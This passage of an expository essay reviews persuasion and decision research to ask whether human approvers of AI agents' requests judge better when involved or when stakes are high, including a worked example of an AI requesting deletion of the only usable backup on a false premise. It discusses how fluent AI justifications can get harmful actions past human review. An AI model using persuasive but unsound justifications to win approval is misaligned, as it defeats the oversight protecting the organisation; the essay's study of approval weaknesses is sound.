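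Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that a replication open to several interpretations should have to rule out the alternatives, just as a new study would. They are particularly concerned that measures may work differently in a new sample. For example, arguments that seemed strong to students in the early 1980s may have seemed ordinary to students in 2014. It is reasonable to ask replicators to rule out alternatives, but the same standard should apply to an original study with about 114 participants and a very large effect.

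All these experiments measured need for cognition, a personality trait that does not rise in an approver because a request is dangerous. People who enjoy thinking may also differ from others in education or knowledge, which random assignment would have evened out. The failed replication in *Many Labs 3* and the successful one in 2017 are therefore both weak evidence about whether involvement has an effect. They are more useful as a guide to how effect sizes in this field change with larger samples. In this case, the best estimate fell by more than half.

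### The razor again, in three countries

In *Does traditional advertising theory apply to the digital world?* (2015), Kerr, Schultz and colleagues varied involvement when they repeated the razor study with 218 students in Australia, 315 in the United Kingdom and 140 in the United States. They reproduced three of 27 findings. The ratings were mostly close to the midpoint of the scale, and involvement made little difference to the effects of the arguments or the endorsers. Kerr and colleagues suggest that a theory developed in the age of mass television may not describe consumers in a digital world.

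The manipulations often failed, which is a simpler explanation for much of the result. The old weak claims, such as floating in water, no longer seemed suitable, so the researchers took new ones from razor manufacturers' websites and had experts match them to the originals. Students in the United States and Australia found the new strong arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones, so the researchers could not measure these students' sensitivity to argument quality.

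Many students in the replication also forgot or never noticed the involvement manipulation. In the original study, 93 per cent of the students who were going to choose a razor remembered this afterwards. In the replication, 75 per cent did in the United States and 70 per cent in the United Kingdom. Only 50 per cent did in Australia, so half of the Australians in this group may not have known that they had anything at stake.

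The British results are harder to dismiss. Students there did find the strong arguments more persuasive, most remembered what they would be choosing, and the sample was about twice the size of the original. Strong arguments raised their ratings of the razor by 0.51 points, compared with 2.00 in 1983, and involvement still made little difference. Because the effect of argument quality was so small, even a doubling of sensitivity to it would be easy to miss, so these results are modest negative evidence. Kerr and colleagues also cite a close 1990 replication by Cole and others, which used slightly different products and found little or no support for the ELM.

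The obvious next step would be a large preregistered experiment, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They could repeat the 1981 design with several thousand people, after checking that the strong and weak arguments still differ. As of late 2026, no such test of involvement seems to have appeared, which is surprising for a finding so prominent in textbooks. Any estimate of the effect's size therefore involves some guesswork.

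### How large a shift to expect

The table gives each main result as the approximate difference between the two groups in sensitivity to argument quality, measured in standard deviations.

| Source of the estimate | Groups compared | Difference in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Eagly, Ohio State researchers | High and low outcome-relevant involvement | 1.1 |
| Johnson and Eagly, other researchers | High and low outcome-relevant involvement | 0.1 |
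| Stiff | High and low involvement, mostly as judged by raters | 0.4 |
| Cacioppo, Petty and Morris | Top and bottom third in need for cognition | 1.8 |
| Ebersole and colleagues, 2016 | Top and bottom third in need for cognition | About 0 |
| Ebersole and colleagues, 2017 | Top and bottom third in need for cognition | 0.7 |

Stiff's figure is only loosely relevant because it mostly concerns the amount of support for a claim, not its quality. The Ohio State figure is probably too high, given how the 1983 result fared in larger samples. The 0.1 figure may be too low if other researchers often failed to make their participants care, as happened in Australia. A reasonable guess for the effect of involvement is an increase of about 0.3 standard deviations, though anything from 0.1 to 0.6 would be unsurprising.

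That guess applies to students, or people like them, who read a short and fairly simple message about something that will soon affect them. In *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019) tested seven well-known effects in social psychology on representative samples of American adults. Six of the effects appeared, but they were notably smaller on average than in past studies of students, and strongest among the adults who most resembled students. An organisation whose approvers are recent graduates may therefore see more of an effect than one with a more varied workforce.

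Small conditional effects are also normal in this field. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The average effects were small, even under the conditions in which researchers expected a choice to matter. Strong and weak arguments usually differ more than two versions of a good message do, so argument quality can have larger effects. But the evidence gives little reason to assume that an effect that is modest on average will be large under the right conditions.

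Suppose an uninvolved approver accepts 80 of every 100 well-argued requests and 71 of every 100 badly argued ones. If agreement follows a bell curve and the approver accepts whatever falls above a fixed point on it, those rates correspond to a sensitivity of 0.3, close to that of the uninvolved students in the 1981 exam study. If involvement increased sensitivity by 0.3, raising agreement with good arguments as much as it lowered agreement with bad ones, the approver would accept 84 of the well-argued requests and 65 of the badly argued ones. With an increase of 1.1, the Ohio State researchers' figure, the approver would accept 92 of the well-argued requests and about half of the badly argued ones.

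## What makes an argument strong, and whether scrutiny finds errors

An approver who accepts well-argued requests and refuses badly argued ones protects people only if the badly argued requests are the harmful ones. The hopeful argument about AI approvals depends on this, because it assumes that weighing arguments separates sound ones, whose reasons are true and support their conclusions, from unsound ones. Most experiments on involvement can't test that assumption, because the researchers chose their strong and weak arguments by how people reacted to them.

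### Strong because people liked it

Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if it prompts mainly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and weak if it prompts mainly unfavourable ones. In 1995 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe noted in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that they admitted having "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious".

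One of the experiment's strong arguments cites a five-year study of comprehensive exams at Duke University. After Duke introduced the exams, its undergraduates' grade point average supposedly rose by 31 per cent, compared with 8 per cent at similar universities without them. The study seems to have been invented for the experiment. The argument counted as strong even though its main figure is odd. On the usual American scale, which stops at 4.0, a 31 per cent rise would take an average of 3.0 to 3.93, or nearly straight As for everyone.

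The strong message in the 1981 exam study used the same kind of evidence, and students agreed with it more when they expected the exam the following year. If that evidence was also invented, involvement made them more willing to believe something false. The students weren't at fault, since they had no way to check the evidence.

The pretest definition also makes it hard to disprove the ELM's prediction that people who think hard will find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, because researchers call an argument strong only if people who thought hard about it reacted well. O'Keefe objected in a 1990 textbook that if an experiment found no difference, researchers would just conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments or failed to make people think. He compared the prediction to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried, in a passage that *A Normative And Empirical Approach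 To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) quotes.

Petty and Cacioppo reply that they use argument quality as a tool for detecting elaboration. A psychologist can use two messages to find out whether people are thinking without knowing what makes one message better, just as a doctor can take a temperature without knowing why mercury expands. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, accepts that researchers can use messages just to produce different states of mind, but adds that such studies reveal little about the messages. Areni (2003), in *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion*, still thought the field needed a better account of why some arguments persuade more than others.

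The reply successfully defends the main finding about involvement. The definition doesn't guarantee that bringing an exam forward by nine years will widen the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, so finding a wider gap is informative. But the reply doesn't help with approvals, because if strong arguments are simply the ones people like after thinking about them, these experiments can't show that thinking makes people like the right ones.

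Petty and Cacioppo state in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that attitudes cannot be correct in any absolute sense. That is reasonable for attitudes toward an exam proposal, since people want different things from a university. It is less reasonable for a request to delete a file, because whether anyone will need the file is a question of fact.

### Desirable consequences and likely ones

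Most arguments in these experiments claim that a proposal would have some consequence. Such an argument can be weak because the consequence is undesirable or because it is unlikely. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, separated these two weaknesses. (They called likelihood "argument strength" and desirability "argument valence", which invites confusion with the usual meaning of a strong argument.) They borrowed partly from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who described an attitude as a sum over the consequences a person has in mind:

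$$A = \sum_i b_i e_i$$

Here $b_i$ is how likely the person thinks consequence $i$ is, and $e_i$ is how good or bad it would be. Suppose a student rates higher starting salaries at +3 and believes there is an 80 per cent chance that an exam would produce them. The argument adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the student's attitude. If the student noticed that the evidence was poor and lowered the chance to 20 per cent, the argument would still add 0.6. If the argument were instead that the exam would make students anxious, which the student rates at −2, then at the same 80 per cent chance it would subtract 1.6.

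On this account, doubt that a consequence is likely can make an argument worthless, but the argument counts against the proposal only if the consequence is undesirable. A researcher who needs a message that draws mainly unfavourable thoughts will therefore tend to end up with arguments that describe undesirable consequences.

When Areni and Lutz asked people to judge Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, the strong and weak arguments differed in how desirable the consequences seemed, but not in how likely they seemed. One weak argument was that the exam would increase students' anxiety. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) reports a similar pattern in other persuasion studies. The consequences in their weak arguments were sometimes less attractive than those in the strong ones, sometimes irrelevant to the participants, and sometimes undesirable, so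 that the arguments worked as counterarguments.

Students can reject an argument of that kind by asking whether they want what it promises, without assessing any evidence. Part of the sensitivity to argument quality in the classic experiments may be only this ability to judge whether an outcome is desirable. That ability would be of limited use to an approver, because AI systems will seldom justify an action by its bad effects. People also mostly agree that freeing storage is good and losing data is bad, but they need to know which of these a deletion will do.

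### Flaws that readers missed

O'Keefe thought the strong exam arguments were also better than the weak ones by independent standards, with more relevant evidence and sources that were less self-interested. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* tested this on 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, half of which were strong. Two judges, one of whom taught argumentation, sorted the reasoning in each argument by type and answered a standard set of questions for that type. If an argument attributed higher grades to harder work, for example, they asked whether another explanation was plausible.

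The table gives the percentage of answers that counted for or against the arguments. Neutral answers make up the rest.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: for the argument | 54.8 | 35.3 |
| Likelihood: against it | 3.0 | 14.6 |
| Desirability: for the argument | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| Desirability: against it | 0.0 | 10.7 |

O'Keefe was right that the strong arguments were better. The weak ones had flaws of both kinds, including many in likelihood, which suggests that Areni and Lutz's participants did not notice them. The judges could probably guess which arguments Petty and Cacioppo had classed as strong, and this may have influenced some answers.

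The researchers then ran an experiment in which the weak arguments differed from the strong ones only in making the promised benefits seem less likely. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a proposal for a final oral exam, which would start either at their own university the next year or at Leiden in about ten years. Every version promised higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. The weak version added that the university where grades had risen by 34 per cent had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. It supported the claim about better teaching by citing a teacher, who had an interest in saying so, and the claim about salaries by citing a single hotel and catering school.

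The flawed arguments were as persuasive as the good ones, even for students at the university that would introduce the exam. Only two of the 302 thoughts that the students listed mentioned the flaws, though half the students had read a version without them, so only about 150 of the thoughts could have done so. The researchers had used pilot tests to check whether readers saw the weaknesses, and had adjusted the text where necessary.

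The lack of a difference in opinion is weak evidence by itself. With 15 students in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about one standard deviation or more among the involved students. The involvement manipulation also barely worked, since its effect on how involved students felt ($t$ = 1.82) is significant only on a one-sided test. The lists of thoughts are stronger evidence, although some students may have noticed a flaw without writing it down.

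In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken separately varied the quality of arguments for the desirability and the likelihood of consequences in one experiment. Better arguments for desirability made a text more persuasive, but better arguments for likelihood did not. Involvement changed neither result. This counts against both the ELM and the idea that scrutiny finds errors, because involvement should at least have made readers more sensitive to the quality of the desirability arguments.

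People notice many flaws in short arguments. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, asked 235 people with no training in argumentation theory how far they accepted 30 claims. Each claim came with a supporting argument based on an analogy, an authority or a further consequence, and some of these arguments broke a rule for good arguments of their type. Participants were sensitive to most, but not all, of the violations. However, every claim was about whether something was desirable, so people could still be poor judges of likelihood. Hoeken, in *The impact of argument strength in health communication*, concludes that arguments which meet independent standards are more convincing, but only by a fairly small margin and only to people who are paying attention.

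### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Approvers often have an opinion about a request before they read the reasons for it. To see how much such opinions matter, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 Americans to rate eight political claims on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true, and then to rate the quality of one argument for or against each claim on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than those that contradicted themselves halfway through, and 1.45 points higher than those that relied on a prominent supporter. Argument ratings differed by 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale.

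Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, found the same pattern among 112 people. Belief moved the ratings by up to 1.2 points, while ratings of good and self-contradictory arguments differed by 0.68. A third paper, by Deans-Browne and Singmann, reports three experiments. In the first, belief had roughly three times the effect of quality, according to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025). FORRT lists only one replication of Deans-Browne and Singmann's paper, the 2024 study, which comes from the same research group.

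These comparisons make belief look more powerful than it usually is, because they compare the widest possible difference of opinion with a fixed difference in quality. In the study of 112 people, each step on the belief scale corresponded to 0.20 points, so it took 3.4 steps to match the effect of quality. Two people just either side of the midpoint are only two steps apart, so the quality of the argument would matter more than their disagreement.

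It is sometimes rational to let belief influence a judgement of quality. An engineer who knows that the company has moved to a new backup system has good reason to find an argument for deleting old copies more convincing. But participants' judgements in one of Deans-Browne and Singmann's checks are hard to defend this way. The researchers built self-contradictory arguments for the left and the right from essentially the same sentences, changing the order and the conclusion. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

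Prior belief also affects how closely people read. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. An approver who expects to say yes may therefore ask hard questions only about requests that look wrong.

Some people are better than others at spotting bad arguments for conclusions they like. In an online study, 1,325 Finns rated how well justified 50 fallacious arguments were, on topics such as cannabis and nuclear power. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 2.63 to fallacies that supported their attitudes and 1.98 to those that opposed them, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. Across the topics, attitudes accounted for an average of 21.0 per cent of the variation in ratings, while a combined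 measure of analytic thinking style and scientific reasoning accounted for 7.4 per cent.

Analytic thinking helped most with fallacies on a participant's own side, where attitudes distorted judgment most. The combined measure of analytic thinking correlated at −0.39 with accepting these fallacies, but only −0.11 with accepting opposing ones. Willingness to revise one's views and skill at scientific reasoning were the most useful traits. Need for cognition, whose link to argument quality had shrunk in larger replications, did not predict overall ratings once the researchers controlled for the other traits.

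Personal attacks were the easiest fallacies to recognise, with an average rating of 1.71. Slippery-slope arguments, which predict consequences without good grounds, were among the hardest at 2.67. That fits the evidence that people have trouble judging likelihood. The participants were fairly well educated, and most knew something about argumentation, so a typical workforce might do worse. A company could select approvers who are good at judging arguments, but people who lack that skill don't gain it because a request is dangerous.

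### Three reasons to delete a backup

Suppose an AI system asks an engineer to approve the deletion of the March backup of a company's customer orders. The deletion would be a mistake, because the April backup is damaged and the March one is the only usable copy. The request might come with any of these justifications:

| | Justification | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The March backup should go because it is due for removal. | It restates the request. |
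| Undesirable | Deleting the March backup will ensure that nobody can restore the March orders. | It is a reason to keep the backup. |
| False | The April backup contains every order in the March one. Engineers restored it successfully last week, and company policy allows the deletion of a copy once a newer one has passed that test. | The test never took place. |

Hoffmann and Catrambone build on a standard that requires reasons to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. An engineer who reads the empty justification with any care will see that it contains no reason. The undesirable justification is relevant but supports the opposite conclusion, which the engineer can see just by asking whether the company wants to lose the orders. The classic experiments suggest that an involved reader might catch these errors.

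The false justification is relevant and would be sufficient if it were true, so the engineer could read it ten times without finding a fault. Close reading might even increase the risk, since someone who skims the request may hesitate, while someone who follows the reasoning will see that the conclusion follows. The AI system need not be lying, since it may have read a schedule that listed the test and assumed the test took place.

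To catch this error, the engineer needs information from outside the request. They could check the test log or try to restore a few orders from the April backup. Remembering that the backup system crashed in April might also be enough. Careful reading still helps, because it shows that the whole case depends on whether the April copy works, which the engineer can then check. High stakes could motivate them to do so. Participants in the persuasion experiments had only the message and what they already knew, so the results don't show whether involved people would look for more information.

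Sometimes the text contains a reason to doubt its argument. For instance, the justification might mention that the engineers had tested the April backup by restoring the orders of one small shop. A careful reader could object that one shop is not enough, but the students in Nijmegen overlooked a similar weakness when a hotel school was used to represent a country's universities.

The value of an approver who is good at judging arguments therefore depends on which mistakes the AI system makes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and that 30 of those have visibly bad justifications while the other 20 rest on false claims. An approver who catches every visible flaw, never checks facts and accepts all the harmless requests will approve 970 requests, of which 20 are harmful. The harmful share falls from 5 per cent of requests to about 2 per cent of approvals. Now suppose a newer system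 makes just as many mistakes but writes better, so that only five of the 50 harmful requests have visible flaws. The same approver, reading just as carefully, will approve 995 requests, of which 45, or about 4.5 per cent, are harmful. The same thing could happen if a company told its existing system to justify its requests more fully.

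## Whether higher stakes improve judgement

High stakes might lead the engineer to check the test log for the April backup, but persuasion experiments are a poor guide to whether they would. Researchers varied whether an issue was relevant to people, but rarely varied the consequences of a mistake. People who read the razor advertisements carelessly risked, at most, getting a bad free razor. Economists and computer scientists have raised the stakes directly, usually by paying people for correct answers.

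### A month's income for a correct answer

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in reasoning, and economists have often objected that people would avoid them if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions for no bonus, then two about a different kind of error for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130). The larger sum was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

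One question was how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The answer is 5 shillings, but many people say 10. Another question was how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. One per cent of the women screened have it, the test detects 80 per cent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. The right answer is about 8 per cent, but most people guess far higher. A third task was to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

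Students spent 39 per cent longer on their answers when offered the larger bonus than when offered the smaller one. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

| Task | Smaller bonus | Larger bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 38 | 48 |
| Mammogram type, in percentages | 11 | 8 |
| Mammogram type, in numbers of women | 25 | 33 |
| Card rule, abstract | 19 | 14 |
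| Card rule, about under-age drinking | 59 | 62 |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after considering an irrelevant number, and that number influenced them about equally at both levels of pay. Enke and colleagues could rule out gains of more than about 4 percentage points on the two most abstract tasks. A panel of 68 experimental economists and Harvard students had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about a quarter.

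The bat-and-ball mistake is easy to spot on checking, because a 10-shilling ball and a 110-shilling bat would together cost 120 shillings. A student who gets the mammogram question wrong could spend several more minutes on it without noticing the error, unless they know how to combine the three percentages. Enke and colleagues conclude that people mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, not effort. High stakes might therefore help an approver catch errors that a second look exposes, such as a justification that contradicts itself, but do little about errors that take specialist knowledge to spot.

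An earlier review by Camerer and Hogarth (1999) also concluded that no replicated study had eliminated this kind of error just by raising incentives. Pay does help with some other tasks. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which money improved performance overall, and a study of online workers in which it improved quality only on tasks where trying harder makes a difference.

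### More time, more caution or better judgement

Higher stakes could make an approver take longer, refuse more requests of every kind, or get better at telling bad requests from good ones. Only the last fits the definition of appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI. The paper defines it as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

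Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates caution from discrimination. Suppose every request looks suspicious to some degree, bad ones more so on average, and the approver refuses everything above a certain threshold. Caution means lowering the threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average bad request and the average good one, measured in standard deviations:

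$$d' = z(R_{bad}) - z(R_{good})$$

$R_{bad}$ and $R_{good}$ are the shares of bad and good requests that the approver refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(10\%) = -1.28$. The same calculation gave a sensitivity of 0.3 for the uninvolved approver, based on acceptance rates of 80 and 71 per cent. Requests now count as good or bad according to whether they are harmful, instead of how well someone argued for them.

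In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 50 are bad. Before the stakes rise, an approver refuses half of the bad requests and a tenth of the good ones.

| | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Threshold | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| More cautious | 35 of 50 | 213 of 950 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| More sensitive | 35 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 1.28 | 1.81 |

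The threshold column shows how far above the average good request the approver starts refusing. With either change, the approver stops ten more bad requests. But the cautious approver also refuses 118 more good ones, and a company that counted only the bad requests stopped could not tell the two approvers apart.

Overall accuracy can hide such shifts too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), analysts judging suspects were about equally accurate with two designs of AI support, but the one that made recommendations led them to require less evidence before confirming a suspect.

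Caution may still be the right response to higher stakes. If wrongly approving a request does ten times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, an approver who wants to minimise harm should refuse whenever the chance that the request is dangerous exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. In the example, the 118 wrong refusals do slightly more harm than the ten averted disasters would have done at a ratio of ten to one, but far less at a hundred to one. A sensible approver would therefore refuse more of the dangerous requests as the stakes rise, even if they had become no better at judging them.

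### When accepting worse advice pays

Higher stakes can also make advice worth checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that overreliance, or agreeing with an AI system when it is wrong, is partly a choice that depends on whether the benefits of checking justify the effort. In one of their experiments, 114 people solved hard mazes with an AI system that sometimes picked the wrong exit. Each person earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They agreed with wrong advice less often in the better-paid half.

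That result supported the idea that pay affects overreliance. But overreliance measures only how often people follow wrong advice, so the result would be the same if people had simply become more suspicious of the system. Also, anyone patient enough to trace the path can check a maze, so the task is more like the bat-and-ball puzzle than the mammogram question.

Holstein and colleagues put the choice into a formula. A person can accept the AI system's answer, which is right with probability $P_{AI}$, or work out their own, which is right with probability $P_H$ but takes effort worth $\lambda$. A right answer earns $\gamma$ and a wrong one costs $\beta$. Accepting is worth $P_{AI}(\gamma + \beta) - \beta$ on average, and solving is worth $P_H(\gamma + \beta) - \beta - \lambda$. A rational person therefore accepts when

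$$P_{AI} \geq P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose an employee who checks is right 95 per cent of the time, the AI system is right 85 per cent of the time, and checking takes effort worth £2. If a right answer is worth £10 to the employee, the cut-off for accepting the system's answer unchecked is 0.95 − 2/10 = 0.75. The system's accuracy is above that, so the employee should accept its answer, even though checking would make a right answer more likely. If a right answer is worth £100, the cut-off rises to 0.93 and the employee should check.

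The £10 or £100 has to be the employee's own loss. If a bad payment costs an insurer a million pounds but causes the employee only £10 worth of trouble, the cut-off stays at 0.75. Very large stakes don't guarantee checking either. They shrink the effort term towards zero, so the person should accept whenever the AI system is more likely to be right than they are. The formula leaves out partial checks, such as opening one log, which could make sense even when the AI system is usually better.

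*Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments presented at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, also treats engagement as having both benefits and drawbacks.

### Paying people to catch an AI system's mistakes

People are not very good at telling right advice from wrong to begin with. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When an AI system contradicted people's own judgement, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong, which is a sensitivity of about 0.4. These people already had an opinion to defend, whereas many approvers see the proposal before forming one.

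Two experiments raised the stakes and measured responses to both right and wrong advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave asked people to solve puzzles like the bat-and-ball question and let them consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant gave the right answer or the tempting wrong one. In their third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and an entry to a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each question whether they had got it right. The other group got neither rewards nor feedback.

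In *Raising the Stakes*, David Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose a disease in invented creatures by looking for symptoms in images. They judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI system's diagnoses, 12 of which were wrong. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus would shrink if accuracy fell below 75 per cent. For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and a £4.50 bonus would shrink if accuracy fell below 90 per cent.

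The table gives the percentage of right and wrong advice that people followed. Shaw and Nave's figures cover questions where participants consulted the assistant. Johnson's are medians for cases where participants had first disagreed with the AI system.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, no pay or feedback | 87.6 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
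| Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback | 92.2 | 57.7 | 1.2 |
| David Johnson, low stakes | 61 | 58 | 0.1 |
| David Johnson, raised stakes | 67 | 67 | 0.0 |

With pay and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart improved by 0.9, about three times the guess of 0.3 for the effect of involvement on sensitivity to argument quality. Much of this gain may come from the feedback, which showed people immediately when the assistant's advice had been wrong. An approver may not learn that a request was harmful for months, if at all. The puzzles were also the only type on which Enke and colleagues had found that money helps. Even with pay and feedback, participants followed more than half of the wrong advice.

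In Johnson's study, the raised-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses and were no more accurate. Across all the images with wrong advice, they made significantly more errors than the low-stakes group. The changes in the table are weaker evidence, because the rise in following wrong advice just missed significance ($p$ = 0.054) and the rise in following right advice was well within chance. Johnson suggests that people who found the images confusing may have deferred to the advice under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility.

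Following the AI system was a poor way to protect the bonus. The system was right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70 per cent, and participants had seen it do equally well in practice rounds that showed the correct answers. Participants who followed it every time would have kept part of the low-stakes bonus, which fell to zero at 60 per cent accuracy, but lost all of the larger, high-stakes bonus, which fell to zero at 75 per cent.

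Johnson also reports that, under raised stakes, participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but his estimates don't quite support this. With low stakes, each extra standard deviation of deliberation time was associated with 3.09 times the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis against wrong advice. Raised stakes multiplied that figure by 0.32, bringing it to about 1, which means that extra time no longer helped but there is little sign that it did harm. The study had only 52 participants, so even this result needs replication.

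### Permission to say "I don't know"

An approver who can't judge a request can usually decline to decide, for instance by passing it to a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether stakes encourage people to decline. They asked questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an AI model that almost always answered these questions wrongly. With stakes, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. Someone less than 50 per cent sure should therefore have declined.

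Three of their experiments varied both access to AI and stakes. The table gives the results of the second, which had 843 participants. In that experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
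| AI available, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without AI, higher stakes made people usefully cautious, in that they gave fewer wrong answers but no more right ones. When AI was available, higher stakes made people consult it less (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and raised the share of right answers from 11 to 16 per cent. Nearly all the AI's advice was wrong, so people would do better by ignoring it for any reason, and the improvement may not reflect better judgement. The experiment can't show whether people distrusted the AI in general or recognised particular mistakes.

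They remained far too willing to answer. Under the payment rule, people with AI access lost an average of 6 cents per question, even though declining every question would have cost them nothing. People without AI lost about half a cent.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments that tested it. In the first, they mentioned the stakes only once, at the start, and the stakes had no significant effect on how often people declined. The reminders added later may explain why the results differed, though the researchers also dropped a question about confidence that might have encouraged guessing. An approval screen that states the possible loss beside each request would be closer to the experiments with reminders.

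### Rewarding people for disagreeing

An organisation could instead pay approvers to think independently. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept an AI system's answer or choose their own. The comparison group earned 6p for any correct answer. A second group earned 3p for a correct answer, plus another 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves.

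The bonus cut the share of the AI system's answers that people accepted outright from 50 to 13 per cent, but acceptance fell most on images where the system tended to do better than people. It fell from 73 to 30 per cent on those images, and from 22 to 15 per cent on images where people tended to do better. If the system's answers to the first group are treated as good advice and its answers to the second as bad advice, sensitivity dropped from about 1.4 to 0.5. Many participants also gamed the scheme by choosing to solve an image and then giving the AI system's answer. The rate was 45 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the comparison group.

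A third group could earn a 6p bonus, but only on images where the AI system was unsure. They kept more of their sensitivity (about 1.2), and Holstein and colleagues report that their accuracy rose significantly, from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent. That gain is doubtful because the reported effect size, a $d$ of 0.09, would normally give a $t$ value of about 0.5 for two groups of 60 people, not the 5.04 in the paper. The weighting seems to have made the data look far more precise than data from 120 people could be. The drop in acceptance is too large for this problem to explain.

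If an employer rewards approvers for challenging requests, the approvers could likewise challenge more requests without getting better at choosing which ones to challenge.

### Described losses and real ones

Researchers can also raise the stakes by describing a more consequential decision. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked 285 American adults to judge advice on eight personal-finance decisions, which varied in their stakes, uncertainty and how easy the advice was to verify. These features mainly affected how people rated risk and safety. Participants received a flat $3, so they had no money at stake when they said whether they would feel comfortable following the advice. Such a study can show that people recognise a dangerous decision, but not that they would take the time to check the figures.

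Johnson combined the two methods, so he couldn't separate the effect of a frightening disease from that of a larger bonus. The description of the disease may have added little, because the median rating of the diagnoses' importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups. He paid everyone the full £4.50, but participants learned this only afterwards, so while working they had reason to think they could lose it.

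The welfare contractor, who earns the same whatever they decide, is closer to Kapadia and colleagues' participants than to Enke and colleagues' students. Conscience might motivate the contractor as money would, but these experiments did not test that. None of the experiments with AI advice put more than a few pounds or dollars at risk, and the one with a month's income at stake involved no AI.

The payments also differed from the incentives in most jobs. Shaw and Nave's participants earned the same for rightly accepting advice as for rightly rejecting it. An approver may be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a thousand sound approvals, which is a reason to refuse more requests. If colleagues complain about waiting for an answer, the same approver has a reason to refuse fewer. Both pressures affect the threshold for approval, and the approver can respond to either without reading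 the justifications more closely.

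## Deference to a trusted source

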